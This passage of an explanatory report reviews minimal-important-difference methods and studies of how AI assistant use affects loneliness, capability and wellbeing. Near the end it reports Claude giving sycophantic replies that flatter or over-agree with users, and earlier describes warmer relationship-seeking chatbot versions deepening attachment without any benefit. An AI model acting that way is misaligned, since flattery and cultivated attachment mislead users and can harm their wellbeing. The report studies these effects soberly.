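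Distribution methods calculate a threshold from the spread of scores or the size of the measurement error, so they need no anchor. The best known rule sets the threshold at half a standard deviation (SD). It comes from *Interpretation of Changes in Health-related Quality of Life*, in which Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich (2003) reviewed published minimally important differences (MIDs) and expressed them in SDs. The average was 0.495, and all but six of the studies came close to half an SD. The rule is attractive because researchers can apply it to any questionnaire without asking patients anything further.

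Farivar and colleagues recalculated the estimates and got a median of 0.42 SD, with averages for individual questionnaires ranging from 0.11 to 2.31. They also found that about a third of the studies measured changes that weren't necessarily small. One included people with AIDS who had become "much better", and another compared lung patients who survived without returning to hospital with those who were readmitted or died. Published minimally important differences were closer to 0.3 SD for questionnaires that place overall health on a single scale of value.

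A threshold in SDs, like an effect size, depends on who takes part, which matters more than whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.5. If wellbeing scores have an SD of 20 in the general public, half an SD is 10 points. In a sample of people with middling scores and an SD of 8, it is 4 points, although nobody's view of what matters has changed. Samples of healthy AI users may also have similar scores, and the rule could set a low threshold for them for that reason alone.

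For this reason the FDA doesn't accept distribution methods as the sole basis for a threshold, though it considers them useful for judging how much scores vary. Half an SD is a reasonable rough figure for planning a study when nothing better exists. To call a result important, researchers need evidence from people who have said what is important to them.

### Where people start and which way they move

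Researchers who use a single MID for everyone assume that a change of a given number of points matters equally anywhere on the scale. If the MID is 4, a fall in symptom score from 15 to 11 should matter to patients, and so should a fall from 5 to 1. The FDA asks companies to check this assumption and allows different thresholds for different starting scores. In one of its hypothetical examples, the threshold ranges from 2 to 8 points and is highest for patients who started with the mildest symptoms.

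Healthy AI users have little room to improve on many scales, and this pattern would make the problem worse. For example, someone who starts 6 points from the best possible score can't improve by 8.

People who report an unusually bad week at the start usually score better the next time, even if their lives haven't changed. A researcher who splits the sample by starting score will therefore see larger gains among the worst-off, and may wrongly conclude that these people need a larger change before they notice it. The FDA warns against this simple split.

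It also asks companies to check whether improvement and deterioration need different thresholds. In the invented table, people who felt a little better gained 6 points and those who felt a little worse lost 4, but people who felt the same also rose by one point. Relative to that group, both changes are 5 points. Farivar and colleagues describe a common shortcut of reversing the sign of the change for people who got worse and averaging everyone together. This gives a larger group but assumes that losses and gains of the same size matter equally.

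Thresholds for worsening are harder to estimate because most medical studies follow people who are receiving treatment. The lung disease study left out patients who got worse because its researchers expected few of them. This gap is serious for AI assistants because some of the main concerns are about harm. A developer that uses a threshold for improvement to decide whether users have become meaningfully lonelier is assuming, without having tested it, that the two thresholds are the same size.

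### How far to trust a published threshold

Devji and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the credibility of anchor based estimates of minimal important differences for patient reported outcomes*, developed a checklist for judging such estimates. Its five core questions are:

- Did patients answer both the questionnaire and the anchor themselves?
- Could they easily understand the anchor, and was it relevant to them?
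- Did the anchor correlate well with the questionnaire?
- Was the estimate precise?
- Did the researchers' cut-off on the anchor represent a small but important change?

When the anchor asks people how much they have changed, there are four more things to check. The first is the time since the first assessment, because people can often remember an earlier state for up to four weeks but not much longer. The other three are how the rating correlates with the first score, the last score and the difference between them. If people mostly base their ratings of change on how they feel on the last day, the ratings will correlate strongly with the last score and hardly at all with the first.

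Independent raters agreed fairly well when they applied the core questions, with coefficients between 0.70 and 0.94. Agreement couldn't be tested for three of the four additional questions because studies reported too little information. *Selecting the optimal MIC for five patient-reported outcome measures*, a 2026 paper on arm injuries, notes that the checklist also has no fixed scoring system. Reviewers have to choose their own cutoff between low and high credibility.

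Estimates have often scored poorly when reviewers have used the checklist. *The minimal important difference of patient-reported outcome measures related to female urinary incontinence* gave low credibility ratings to all 78 anchor-based estimates it found. The anchors were nearly always understandable and answered by the patients themselves. But 61 of the estimates were too imprecise, and for 42 the cut-off on the anchor didn't represent a small but important change. All 78 came from ten studies, so a few weak designs account for many of the failures.

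The published values below come from Jaeschke and colleagues, the asthma study, and Farivar and colleagues. They show how much the MID depends on the concept and the method.

| What the questions cover | People | Anchor | Estimated MID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function | Patients with chronic heart and lung disease, in three studies | Patients' ratings of their own change | About 0.5 points per question, with seven answers |
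| Quality of life with asthma | 39 adults | Patients' ratings of their own change | 0.42 to 0.58 points per question, with seven answers |
| Emotional wellbeing (SF-36) | 693 people with rheumatoid arthritis | Five, from patients' reports to joint tenderness | 0.05 to 0.39 SD |
| Social functioning (SF-36) | The same 693 people | The same five | 0.28 to 0.43 SD |
| Bodily pain (SF-36) | The same 693 people | The same five | 0.42 to 0.83 SD |

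The FDA expects a company that takes a threshold from the literature to explain why it should apply to the new trial. Relevant differences include the patients, their usual care, country, year, questionnaire version and length of follow-up. A study of healthy people who use an AI assistant at work would need a detailed justification for using a threshold from people with arthritis, or a depression-score threshold from patients who had just started treatment.

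### What one step on a questionnaire is worth

A questionnaire's scoring limits how small an important change can be for one person. The next table covers the WHO-5, the short Warwick-Edinburgh scale and the short UCLA scale, which are candidates for studies of AI users. It also includes the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, two common questionnaires about symptoms of depression and anxiety. The figures follow from the scoring rules and aren't estimates of what matters to people.

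| Scale | Possible totals | Smallest possible change | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | 0 to 100 | 4 | 4% |
| PHQ-9 | 0 to 27 | 1 | 4% |
| GAD-7 | 0 to 21 | 1 | 5% |
| Warwick-Edinburgh, 7 statements (raw score) | 7 to 35 | 1 | 4% |
| UCLA, 3 questions with three answers | 3 to 9 | 1 | 17% |

According to the FDA, a threshold on a converted scale must be at least as large as one step on one of the original questions. An individual threshold of 3 points on the WHO-5 would be too small, because one step on a question changes the converted score by 4 points. On the short UCLA scale, one step covers a sixth of the range, so the scale may be too coarse to show a small but important change in one person's loneliness. An average across many people can move by much less than a step.

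Some measures hardly need a threshold because their units are familiar. The FDA's example is the number of times a patient wakes at night to urinate, and the number of evenings a user spent with friends last week is similar. Most readers can judge whether one more evening a week is a large change, but few could judge a 4-point rise on the WHO-5.

### The FDA's draft approach

The FDA published its fourth guidance as a draft in April 2023. No final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists the drug guidances issued from January to 20 October 2026, so the guidance was probably still a draft in late 2026.

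The draft defines a *meaningful score difference* as a difference between two scores that patients would regard as meaningful. Companies should estimate and state a range of values for it before the main trial. In the FDA's worked example, patients taking one of two products answer a questionnaire about functioning, scored from 0 to 20. Earlier studies with three anchors suggest that a difference of 3 to 5 points is meaningful. If the whole margin of error around the difference between the products lies above 5, most patients would probably consider the average benefit meaningful. If it lies lower or overlaps the range, the company has to look more closely at who benefited.

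A company that can't estimate the range beforehand may ask participants in exit interviews whether any change was meaningful to them. The FDA generally wants this only when participants don't know which treatment they received. People in a trial of an AI assistant nearly always know, so their answers would be a weak basis for a threshold.

The draft also describes *meaningful score regions*, which divide the scale into ranges that correspond to recognisable experiences. On a mobility scale from 0 to 100, for example, people who score 40 might typically have "much difficulty" climbing stairs, while people who score 60 have "little difficulty". A rise in the average from 40 to 60 is then easy to picture. For loneliness, researchers could find out how people who call themselves mildly, moderately or severely lonely typically score.

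Whether a change crosses from one region to another depends on where it starts as well as how large it is. If a loneliness scale runs from 0 to 20 and every region is 5 points wide, averages of 9 and 11 fall in different regions, while averages of 11 and 15 could fall in the same one despite being twice as far apart. The draft's test is therefore whether the effect is larger than the widest region, because an effect that large must cross a boundary wherever it occurs.

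Weinfurt (2026), in *Expanding the toolbox to interpret meaningfulness of treatment effects*, and two fellow panellists pointed out that this test is very demanding. If four regions cover a scale from 0 to 100, at least one must be 25 points or wider, so an effect would have to exceed 25 points to pass, which is very rare. The draft says that a smaller effect may still be meaningful for some patients and not others, depending on where they started, and asks for further analysis.

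The regions may also be impossible to draw. In one trial from the conference slides, a performance test had a correlation of only 0.12 with patients' own ratings of severity, and the scores of people in different categories overlapped too much for any boundaries to make sense. In another example the correlation was 0.54, and the scores could only separate "none or mild" from "moderate or severe". The slides also raise doubts about using regions when participants resemble one another. Most healthy AI users might fall in the "not lonely" region both before and after a study, in which case the method would miss smaller changes that they care about.

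Weinfurt argues more broadly that the field had narrowed to one main method, in which patients rate their change or severity and researchers set a threshold for individuals. The draft encourages a wider choice of methods. This is useful for AI research, where a study may need one method to describe a user's loneliness and another to decide whether a difference between two versions of an assistant is worth acting on.

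### Why a threshold for one person doesn't fit an average

An average effect smaller than the minimal important difference (MID) for one person can still matter. Suppose the MID is 0.5 SD, and people with an AI assistant improve by an average of 0.1 SD more than people without one. The average effect is only a fifth of the MID, but people's wellbeing rises and falls anyway, so a small shift in the average changes how many of them improve by at least 0.5 SD.

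The next table compares two ways the assistant could raise the average change in wellbeing by 0.1, assuming that changes without the assistant follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.

| | Average change | Improve by at least 0.5 | Worsen by at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 0 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| The assistant adds 0.1 for everyone | 0.1 | 34.5% | 27.4% |
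| The assistant adds 1.0 for one person in ten | 0.1 | 34.7% | 28.4% |

If everyone gains 0.1 from the assistant, the share of people who improve meaningfully rises from 30.9% to 34.5%, or about 36,000 more people in a million users. These people would have improved by nearly enough without the assistant, and the extra 0.1 took them past the threshold. In the last row, 100,000 people each gain twice the MID from the assistant, and the rest gain nothing from it.

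The average is the same in both cases, and the share who improve is almost the same. A report that "one extra person in 28 improved" would fit either case equally well, although it sounds like a large benefit for a few people. Researchers could look for the difference by testing whether the assistant helps some groups of users more than others, such as people who live alone, provided they choose those groups beforehand.

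The main reason not to dismiss a group average that falls below an individual threshold is that some people may still benefit meaningfully. The FDA's 2006 draft noted that this can happen when only a modest fraction of people respond to a treatment, even if the average effect is very small. It also noted that the threshold for calling one person's change meaningful is generally larger than the one for comparing group averages. Dismissing small averages has practical consequences. In early 2008, the British media reported a meta-analysis as showing that a common class of antidepressants didn't work for mild to moderate depression. *Estimating the number needed to treat from continuous outcomes in randomised controlled trials* uses that episode to introduce the problem of judging small average differences.

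Researchers can present both the average and the shares. *How a well-grounded minimal important difference can enhance transparency of labelling claims* recommends reporting how many people in each group improve by the MID and how many worsen by it. Both figures need the comparison group. In the example, 31% of people improve meaningfully without any assistant, so a developer that surveyed only its own users could truthfully report that 31% had become meaningfully happier even if its product had no effect.

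The share of people who improved makes a poor main result, though, because sorting people into "improved" and "not improved" discards information. Someone who gains 0.49 counts the same as someone who loses 2. A trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.1 SD effect by comparing averages, but about 2,650 by comparing the shares who improved. FDA staff therefore recommended in 2023 that companies usually analyse the scores directly and then use thresholds to help explain the result.

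They also warned against averaging percentage changes. If one user's loneliness score rises from 10 to 20 (up 100%) and another's falls from 20 to 10 (down 50%), the average percentage change is a 25% rise, although the average score hasn't changed.

### Do small changes matter when many people have them?

A popular AI assistant may reach far more people than most medicines. If it makes each of 10 million users lonelier by 0.1 SD, few will notice, but under the same assumptions as before, about 360,000 more people will become meaningfully lonelier in the period studied. The paper on continuous outcomes gives the example of a 5 mmHg change in blood pressure, which may matter a great deal to a population but very little to any one patient.

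A small shift in the average score has a larger proportional effect on the number of people at the extremes. Suppose researchers call people severely lonely if they score at least 2 SD above the average. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of people do. If everyone's loneliness rises by 0.1 SD, that share rises to 2.9%, an increase of about a quarter. This calculation assumes that severely lonely people are affected as much as everyone else. They could be affected less, or much more, so researchers who want to know the effect on them have to include enough of them in the study.

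Whether a small effect deserves action also depends on the drawbacks of acting. Jaeschke and colleagues included drawbacks in their definition, but the anchor method leaves them out, since people who say they feel a little better haven't been asked what they would give up for that improvement. *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*, a 2026 paper on running large trials, recommends asking people directly how much benefit would make a treatment worth its time, expense and risks. To be worthwhile, an hour a day with an AI companion should have to help a lonely person more than a setting that takes no time. By the same reasoning, a developer that can remove a slightly harmful feature with few drawbacks has a good reason to do so even if no user would notice the difference.

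The argument from large numbers only works if the small effect is real, and a bigger sample doesn't remove bias. On the invented ten-question loneliness scale, people who start counting the assistant as "someone to talk to" can score 3 points lower without becoming less lonely. If one in five people with an assistant make this change, the group's average falls by 0.6 points, which is 0.1 SD if scores have an SD of 6. That is the same size as the effect that seemed to help so many people.

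In a trial where everyone knows who has the assistant, expectations and uneven dropout could easily produce an average difference of 0.1 SD, so a difference of that size is weak evidence of benefit or harm on its own. It becomes more convincing if it also appears in measures that are harder to influence, such as a partner's count of the evenings the person spends with friends. Researchers could also ask about something the assistant can't plausibly change, such as noise from the neighbours. If people with the assistant also report 0.1 SD less noise, the difference in wellbeing probably comes mostly from a change in how they answer questions.

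## What have studies of real users found?

Researchers have taken AI assistants away from regular users, assigned people to chatbots that behave differently, and surveyed the same users months apart. The average effects they found on loneliness and wellbeing are small, mostly below 0.2 standard deviations (SD). Participants' expectations or uneven dropout could account for effects that small, so interpreting them depends heavily on how each study was done.

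### What happens when people stop using assistants

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

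About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.01 to 0.19 SD.

On the eight-question loneliness scale that Fang and colleagues used in their four-week trial of ChatGPT, this effect of 0.10 SD would be about 0.08 points. Answers run from 1 to 4, and people's average answers had an SD of 0.77. A 0.08-point change would appear if three in five people changed only one of their eight answers, by one step in the same direction.

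The two-week group also reported seeing people in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and having more social support (by 0.10 SD). In short daily surveys they reported more social interactions, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, although it also grew over that period. Working time hardly differed between the groups.

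In about 8% of written answers, people in the two-week group said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for something, such as a recipe, that they would otherwise have asked an AI assistant for. Another 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. But 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, and 9% reported worse or mixed interactions.

Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood or general psychological wellbeing, so the trial supports a claim about loneliness but not about wellbeing as a whole.

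### How solid is the loneliness result?

Participants' expectations are the most obvious alternative explanation. Everyone knew how long they had to go without AI, and someone who gives up a screen-based habit for two weeks may expect to become more sociable. The one-day break partly controlled for this because both groups gave something up, but it is unlikely to have raised the same expectations as a two-week break.

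A misreading of the questions is a less likely explanation for the improvement. People who count an assistant as "someone to talk to" would report less company after giving it up, so the misreading would make the improvement in this trial look smaller.

Dropout is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the others only $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group had become 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed, while those who left the two-week group were no different from those who stayed, dropout alone would produce a difference of 0.10 SD between the groups. The researchers got similar estimates when they gave more weight to people who resembled the dropouts, but weighting corrects only for differences they measured.

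The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. If giving up AI had no effect, chance would still produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. The researchers made separate predictions for loneliness and mood but did not correct for testing both. A strict correction would double the figure to nearly 6%, just above the usual 5% limit. They had also planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but their main analysis used all five. An analysis closer to the original plan gave results of similar size.

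Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered another survey. The two-week group was now 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group. This estimate is larger than the earlier one, but its margin of error runs from about 0.03 to 0.30 SD, so the effect may not have grown. The two-week group also said they were still using AI less than the others, but the difference in use was not significant among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records.

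At the follow-up, people who had gone two weeks without AI felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 SD each, though neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such effects may take longer to develop. People may also have felt more capable because they could use their assistants again after managing without them. A survey of feelings can't separate these explanations.

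The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. That leaves out many of those who rely on it most, such as the Ukrainian office worker who speaks to friends through a program built with Claude. Two weeks without AI might be much lonelier for them than for the participants.

### Does it matter how the chatbot behaves?

Fang and colleagues compared different ways of using ChatGPT. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics, for nine combinations in all. They told all 981 people in their final sample to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, so the trial can't show whether using it is better than not using it. According to OpenAI, the MIT Media Lab conducted the trial, though four of the paper's eleven authors work at OpenAI.

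Versions of the paper differ on what the trial found. One reported no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Another, dated March 2025, reported that people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The loneliness coefficients were 0.03 and 0.04, which is about 0.05 SD at most, whether they are in points or in SDs.

There is good reason to prefer the finding of no effect. The March analysis compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but their assigned condition affected how long they spent. On average, people used text for 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the expressive voice for 6.16. Someone who spent six minutes a day on text was therefore unusually keen to use the chatbot, while someone who spent six minutes on the expressive voice was typical. If lonely people tend to be keener, this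 comparison will make voice look better than text even if voice has no effect.

In the March version, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot at the end of the study, after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more because of it. Across the whole sample, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. The study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues point out that they can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

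The trial also had little chance of showing a drop in dependence, because the average scores for emotional dependence (1.45) and problematic use (1.20) were close to the scale's minimum of 1. The researchers first measured both after people had used the chatbot for a week, so they would have missed any increase in the first few days.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which meant showing emotion, joking, claiming personal experiences and taking an interest in the user as a friend would. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, ranging from cold and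 formal to very warm.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks. They also varied the topic, with some people discussing emotional matters and others politics. About 89% completed the trial. In a second trial, they asked 1,506 other people to have one conversation and return a month later, and 87% completed it. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and others at Oxford.

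On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the versions that avoided relationships in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They never found the relationship-seeking versions noticeably more helpful.

Meanwhile, attachment grew over the month. On average, people with the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points more connected and understood. Sadness at parting increased each week, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, while the feeling of being understood declined. Liking and attachment were both highest at moderate warmth and lower with the warmest version.

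Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to users' psychosocial health from four weeks of use. With this many people, a simple comparison of the two trials would have a margin of error of about 0.07 SD, so a benefit of 0.2 SD would probably have shown up if the questionnaires could register it. Each participant in the main trial talked to only one version and had little reason to guess that others were talking to a warmer or colder one. Participants' expectations are therefore less of a problem for comparisons between versions than in the trial that took assistants away.

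These results are a practical reason to measure people's opinions of a product separately from their wellbeing. A developer that chose among the five versions by asking people's opinions after one conversation would have picked a warm one, overestimated how much people would enjoy it a month later, and learned nothing about whether it helped them.

### Surveys of heavy users

OpenAI also studied existing ChatGPT users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. An 11-question pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users.

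The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did so. The questions were mostly about how people saw ChatGPT, so the survey can't show whether power users were lonelier or less happy with their lives. People also chose whether to respond. The pop-up appeared only on the website, while the voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many of the users the researchers most wanted to reach may never have seen it.

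The researchers also ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and other emotional content. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs, so an average across all users would reveal little about the people who use ChatGPT most emotionally.

A larger survey did measure symptoms, and Roy Perlis of Harvard Medical School and colleagues analysed answers from more than 20,000 US adults. Harvard Kennedy School reports that people who used AI more had more symptoms of depression and anxiety and were more irritable. The analysis compared different people, so depression may have led some of them to use AI more, rather than the reverse.

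### Following companion users for a year

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas. They surveyed 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. They measured wellbeing with the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, and also looked at how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

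People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who did had slightly lower wellbeing. Through this continued use, someone whose initial use was 1 SD more intensive had wellbeing about 0.03 SD lower at the end. Initial intensity made no significant further difference to wellbeing.

Time spent with other people in person accounted for much of the link between intensity of use and wellbeing. At the second survey, 1 SD more intensive use was associated with 0.17 SD less time with others, and 1 SD more time with others was associated with 0.14 to 0.15 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect on wellbeing of about −0.02 SD.

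Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that chatbots displace human company. The result fits that explanation, but the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time. A person who becomes depressed might stop seeing friends and start talking to a chatbot more, which would produce the same answers. The wellbeing questionnaire also includes questions about support and belonging, so its scores are almost certain to correlate with time spent with others.

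Another problem is that 743 people didn't return. Of those who did, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and some of the 743 may also have quit because they were unhappy or had lost interest.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed a much smaller group. In a five-week experiment in 2024, 89 people talked to an AI assistant about social and emotional matters for at least 10 minutes a day, while 60 used AI as they normally would. Attachment increased in the first group, but dependence did not increase in either. A year later, 114 of the 149 participants completed a survey about problematic use, such as being unable to stop thinking about AI or letting it interfere with other activities.

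People who were more motivated to use AI tended to report more problematic use a year later, whether they used it for information, entertainment, company or escape. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did. But the problematic use questionnaire also covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is one way of managing feelings, so some of the link comes from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

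Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't tell whether it had increased. They also dropped two of the original 11 questions, added one and changed the answer scale. As they point out, published cut-offs for the original questionnaire don't apply to their scores.

### Anthropic's study of Claude users

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users of its assistant Claude, and in September it surveyed 624 of them again. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) presents the results. Huxiu's Chinese article *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* ("Has your life improved since AI arrived?", 2026) summarises the company's full 47-page account.

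Anthropic measured four parts of wellbeing: life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Self-knowledge covers whether people know what they believe about important matters and rely on their own judgement. Anthropic also designed a measure of *intentional use*, or whether people use AI deliberately and feel in control of it. In March, 86% said their use was a considered choice and 76% said they could control how much they used it, but 38% sometimes used it out of habit rather than need.

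| Part of wellbeing | Share who rated it positively in March | Correlation with intentional use | Change by September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 70% | 0.17 | Not significant |
| Capability | 92% | 0.21 | From 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
| Self-knowledge | 85% | 0.36 | Not significant |
| Relationships | 60% | 0.29 | Not significant |

Intentional use was more closely linked to wellbeing than the amount of use was. Time on Claude's website and app, active days and number of conversations had almost no relation to any of the four measures. People who spent more time with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with their lives, but they may also have had higher incomes.

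The correlations with intentional use are modest. The largest, 0.36, is with self-knowledge. Intentional use accounts for about 13% of the differences between people in self-knowledge and about 3% in life satisfaction. When Anthropic adjusted for some people's tendency to rate themselves highly on everything, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships changed fairly little, and the other two weakened.

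The questions themselves may partly explain the link with self-knowledge. Someone who thinks carefully before acting will probably say both that they rely on their own judgement and that their AI use is a considered choice, whatever effect AI has on them. Anthropic similarly suggests that people who know what they want find it easier to decide when to use AI. An app that prompted users to reflect on their habits might therefore not improve their wellbeing, even though deliberate users are doing better.

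### Did users become less capable?

Of the four measures, only capability fell significantly, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale. Huxiu lists four statements about capability. If the score is their average, this fall is equivalent to about one person in three moving down one step on one statement.

The largest drop, 0.12 points, was on a statement about continually gaining new knowledge and skills. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people may feel they are progressing more slowly than before. People can learn more slowly without losing skills, so the result is weaker evidence of lost ability than the word "capability" suggests.

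Among people aged 18 to 24, the score fell by 0.27 points, three times the average fall. Many young people start a course or a job in September, and being new to it could lower their confidence. Anthropic found no sign that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall.

In interviews with 535 participants, four in five said they had improved a skill or gained a new one, 29% had handed a skill over to AI, and 15% said a skill had got worse. A quarter of those aged 18 to 24 mentioned a decline, compared with 7% of those aged 45 or over. Relying on AI was part of 69% of the descriptions of new skills and 39% of the descriptions of improved ones.

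People who had handed over or lost a skill did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other people rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that they may have begun to count what they can do with AI as their own ability. This would be a response shift, as when a copywriter rates herself higher while her unaided writing gets worse. If such shifts are common, the capability score could fail to reflect a real loss of skill.

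The company acknowledges that it had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude and didn't test anyone's skills, so it can't say whether AI caused the changes. It also notes that its groups of very heavy users were small, and that averages can hide opposite effects in different people. Only 28% of the original participants took part in September. People who had stopped using Claude may have been harder to reach, and they are the most likely to have been unhappy with it.

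Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in finding that their products do no harm, though Anthropic did publish an unwelcome result about capability. Researchers at both companies could link users' answers to usage records that outsiders don't normally have, which makes this part of their work hard for others to repeat.

### Why do the results differ?

The studies have conflicting findings about whether time spent with AI matters and whether AI use affects people's relationships. They also differ in almost every part of their design.

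| Study | Comparison | How people used AI | Length | Stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI or one day without it | Mainly as a tool | 2 weeks, then 2 more | 80% at two weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | Nine ways of using ChatGPT | Daily conversations, meant to last at least 5 minutes | 4 weeks | 981 in the final sample |
| Kirk and colleagues | Five versions of a model | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday, as assigned | 4 weeks | 89% |
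| Zhang and colleagues | More and less involved users | Companionship and role play | About 12 months | 37% |
| Suh and colleagues | People with different motives | As they chose, after an experiment | About 12 months | 77% |
| Anthropic | The same people over time, and different users | As they chose | 6 months | 28% |

People who spent more time with AI did worse in the trial by Fang and colleagues and in the Harvard survey, but not in Anthropic's study. What people used the time for probably explains some of the difference. A programmer on a good salary and a lonely person who can't sleep may both spend three hours a day with an assistant, so in a sample with many programmers, the link between hours and unhappiness could disappear. In the trial, everyone had a short daily task, and those who kept talking well beyond it may have been looking for company.

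The studies also measured different outcomes. Fang and colleagues used a loneliness scale, while Anthropic asked how people felt about their relationships in general. A user might be satisfied with their marriage and friendships and still feel lonely on most weekdays.

Anthropic found no significant change in relationships over six months, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that people saw more of others once they stopped using AI. Both findings could be true. Suppose a user started asking an assistant instead of colleagues in 2024 and has had fewer conversations at work ever since. Surveys in March and September 2026 would both show the same reduced level. Taking the assistant away could reveal the effect, because that would change the user's habits during the study.

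Anthropic's interviews revealed more than its scores, possibly because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. Of the 578 people interviewed about relationships, 48% saw no change, but 7% had begun turning to AI instead of asking other people for help, and 5% described friction or distance. Others had gained, such as the 8% who used AI to prepare for conversations.

Studies can also appear to conflict because they question people at different times. Suh and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to an AI companion briefly reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard. In their Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues found lower wellbeing among people who were still heavily involved with chatbots after a year. Chatbots could relieve loneliness at first and still do harm over time, though this study can't show that they caused the lower wellbeing.

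Effects may also differ between models, so results from a cold model may be a poor guide to a warm one. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was mildly relationship-seeking, at about a quarter of the strength of their warmest version. They also found that models released from 2023 to 2025 became more relationship-seeking over time.

### Are the effects large enough to matter?

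The thresholds researchers have estimated for patients are mostly around 0.3 to 0.5 SD. The loneliness result (0.10 SD) and the follow-up result (0.16 SD) are both well below that. But those thresholds apply to one person's change, and some people may have benefited meaningfully even though the average effect was small.

Only some of the results can be compared with such a threshold. The ratings of how engaging a model is in Kirk and colleagues' study measure people's opinion of the product, so a wellbeing threshold doesn't apply to them. The fall of 0.09 points in capability can't be expressed in SDs without knowing how widely scores varied. Anthropic designed its own measure of intentional use, so there was no earlier research to take a threshold from.

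The best available estimate is that a two-week break from assistants used mainly as tools makes people slightly less lonely and leaves their general wellbeing about the same. For short daily conversations with a chatbot over four weeks, the best estimate is that warmth and voice make little difference to wellbeing, even when people enjoy them or become attached. A large average benefit or harm within a month looks unlikely in the groups these trials studied, but effects of 0.1 SD in either direction remain possible.

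### Rare harms, children and years of use

A trial of a few thousand people is far too small to detect a rare, severe harm. If a month of daily conversations triggered a mental health crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 participants would have about an 82% chance of including no such case. Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 400 million in early 2025. At the same rate, more than 40,000 of them would be affected.

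Trials are also safer than ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues rightly limited the conversations to a few minutes and monitored participants throughout. Someone in a crisis who talks to an AI companion until morning is in a very different situation. To learn about such cases, researchers have to look for them directly, for example through doctors, families and incident reports, and then find out what role the AI played.

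Children are largely missing from this research. Kirk and colleagues and Suh and colleagues studied adults, participants in Fang and colleagues' trial were 40 on average, and the youngest age group in Anthropic's results is 18 to 24. Yet Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion. Results from 40-year-olds may not apply to teenagers, particularly since young adults reported the largest declines in capability in Anthropic's study.

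None of the studies followed people for much longer than a year, and the products changed even in that time. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found clearly sycophantic replies, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, in 8% of women's conversations with Claude and 2.6% of men's. By September the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, so people who answered both of its surveys were in effect using a different assistant the second time.

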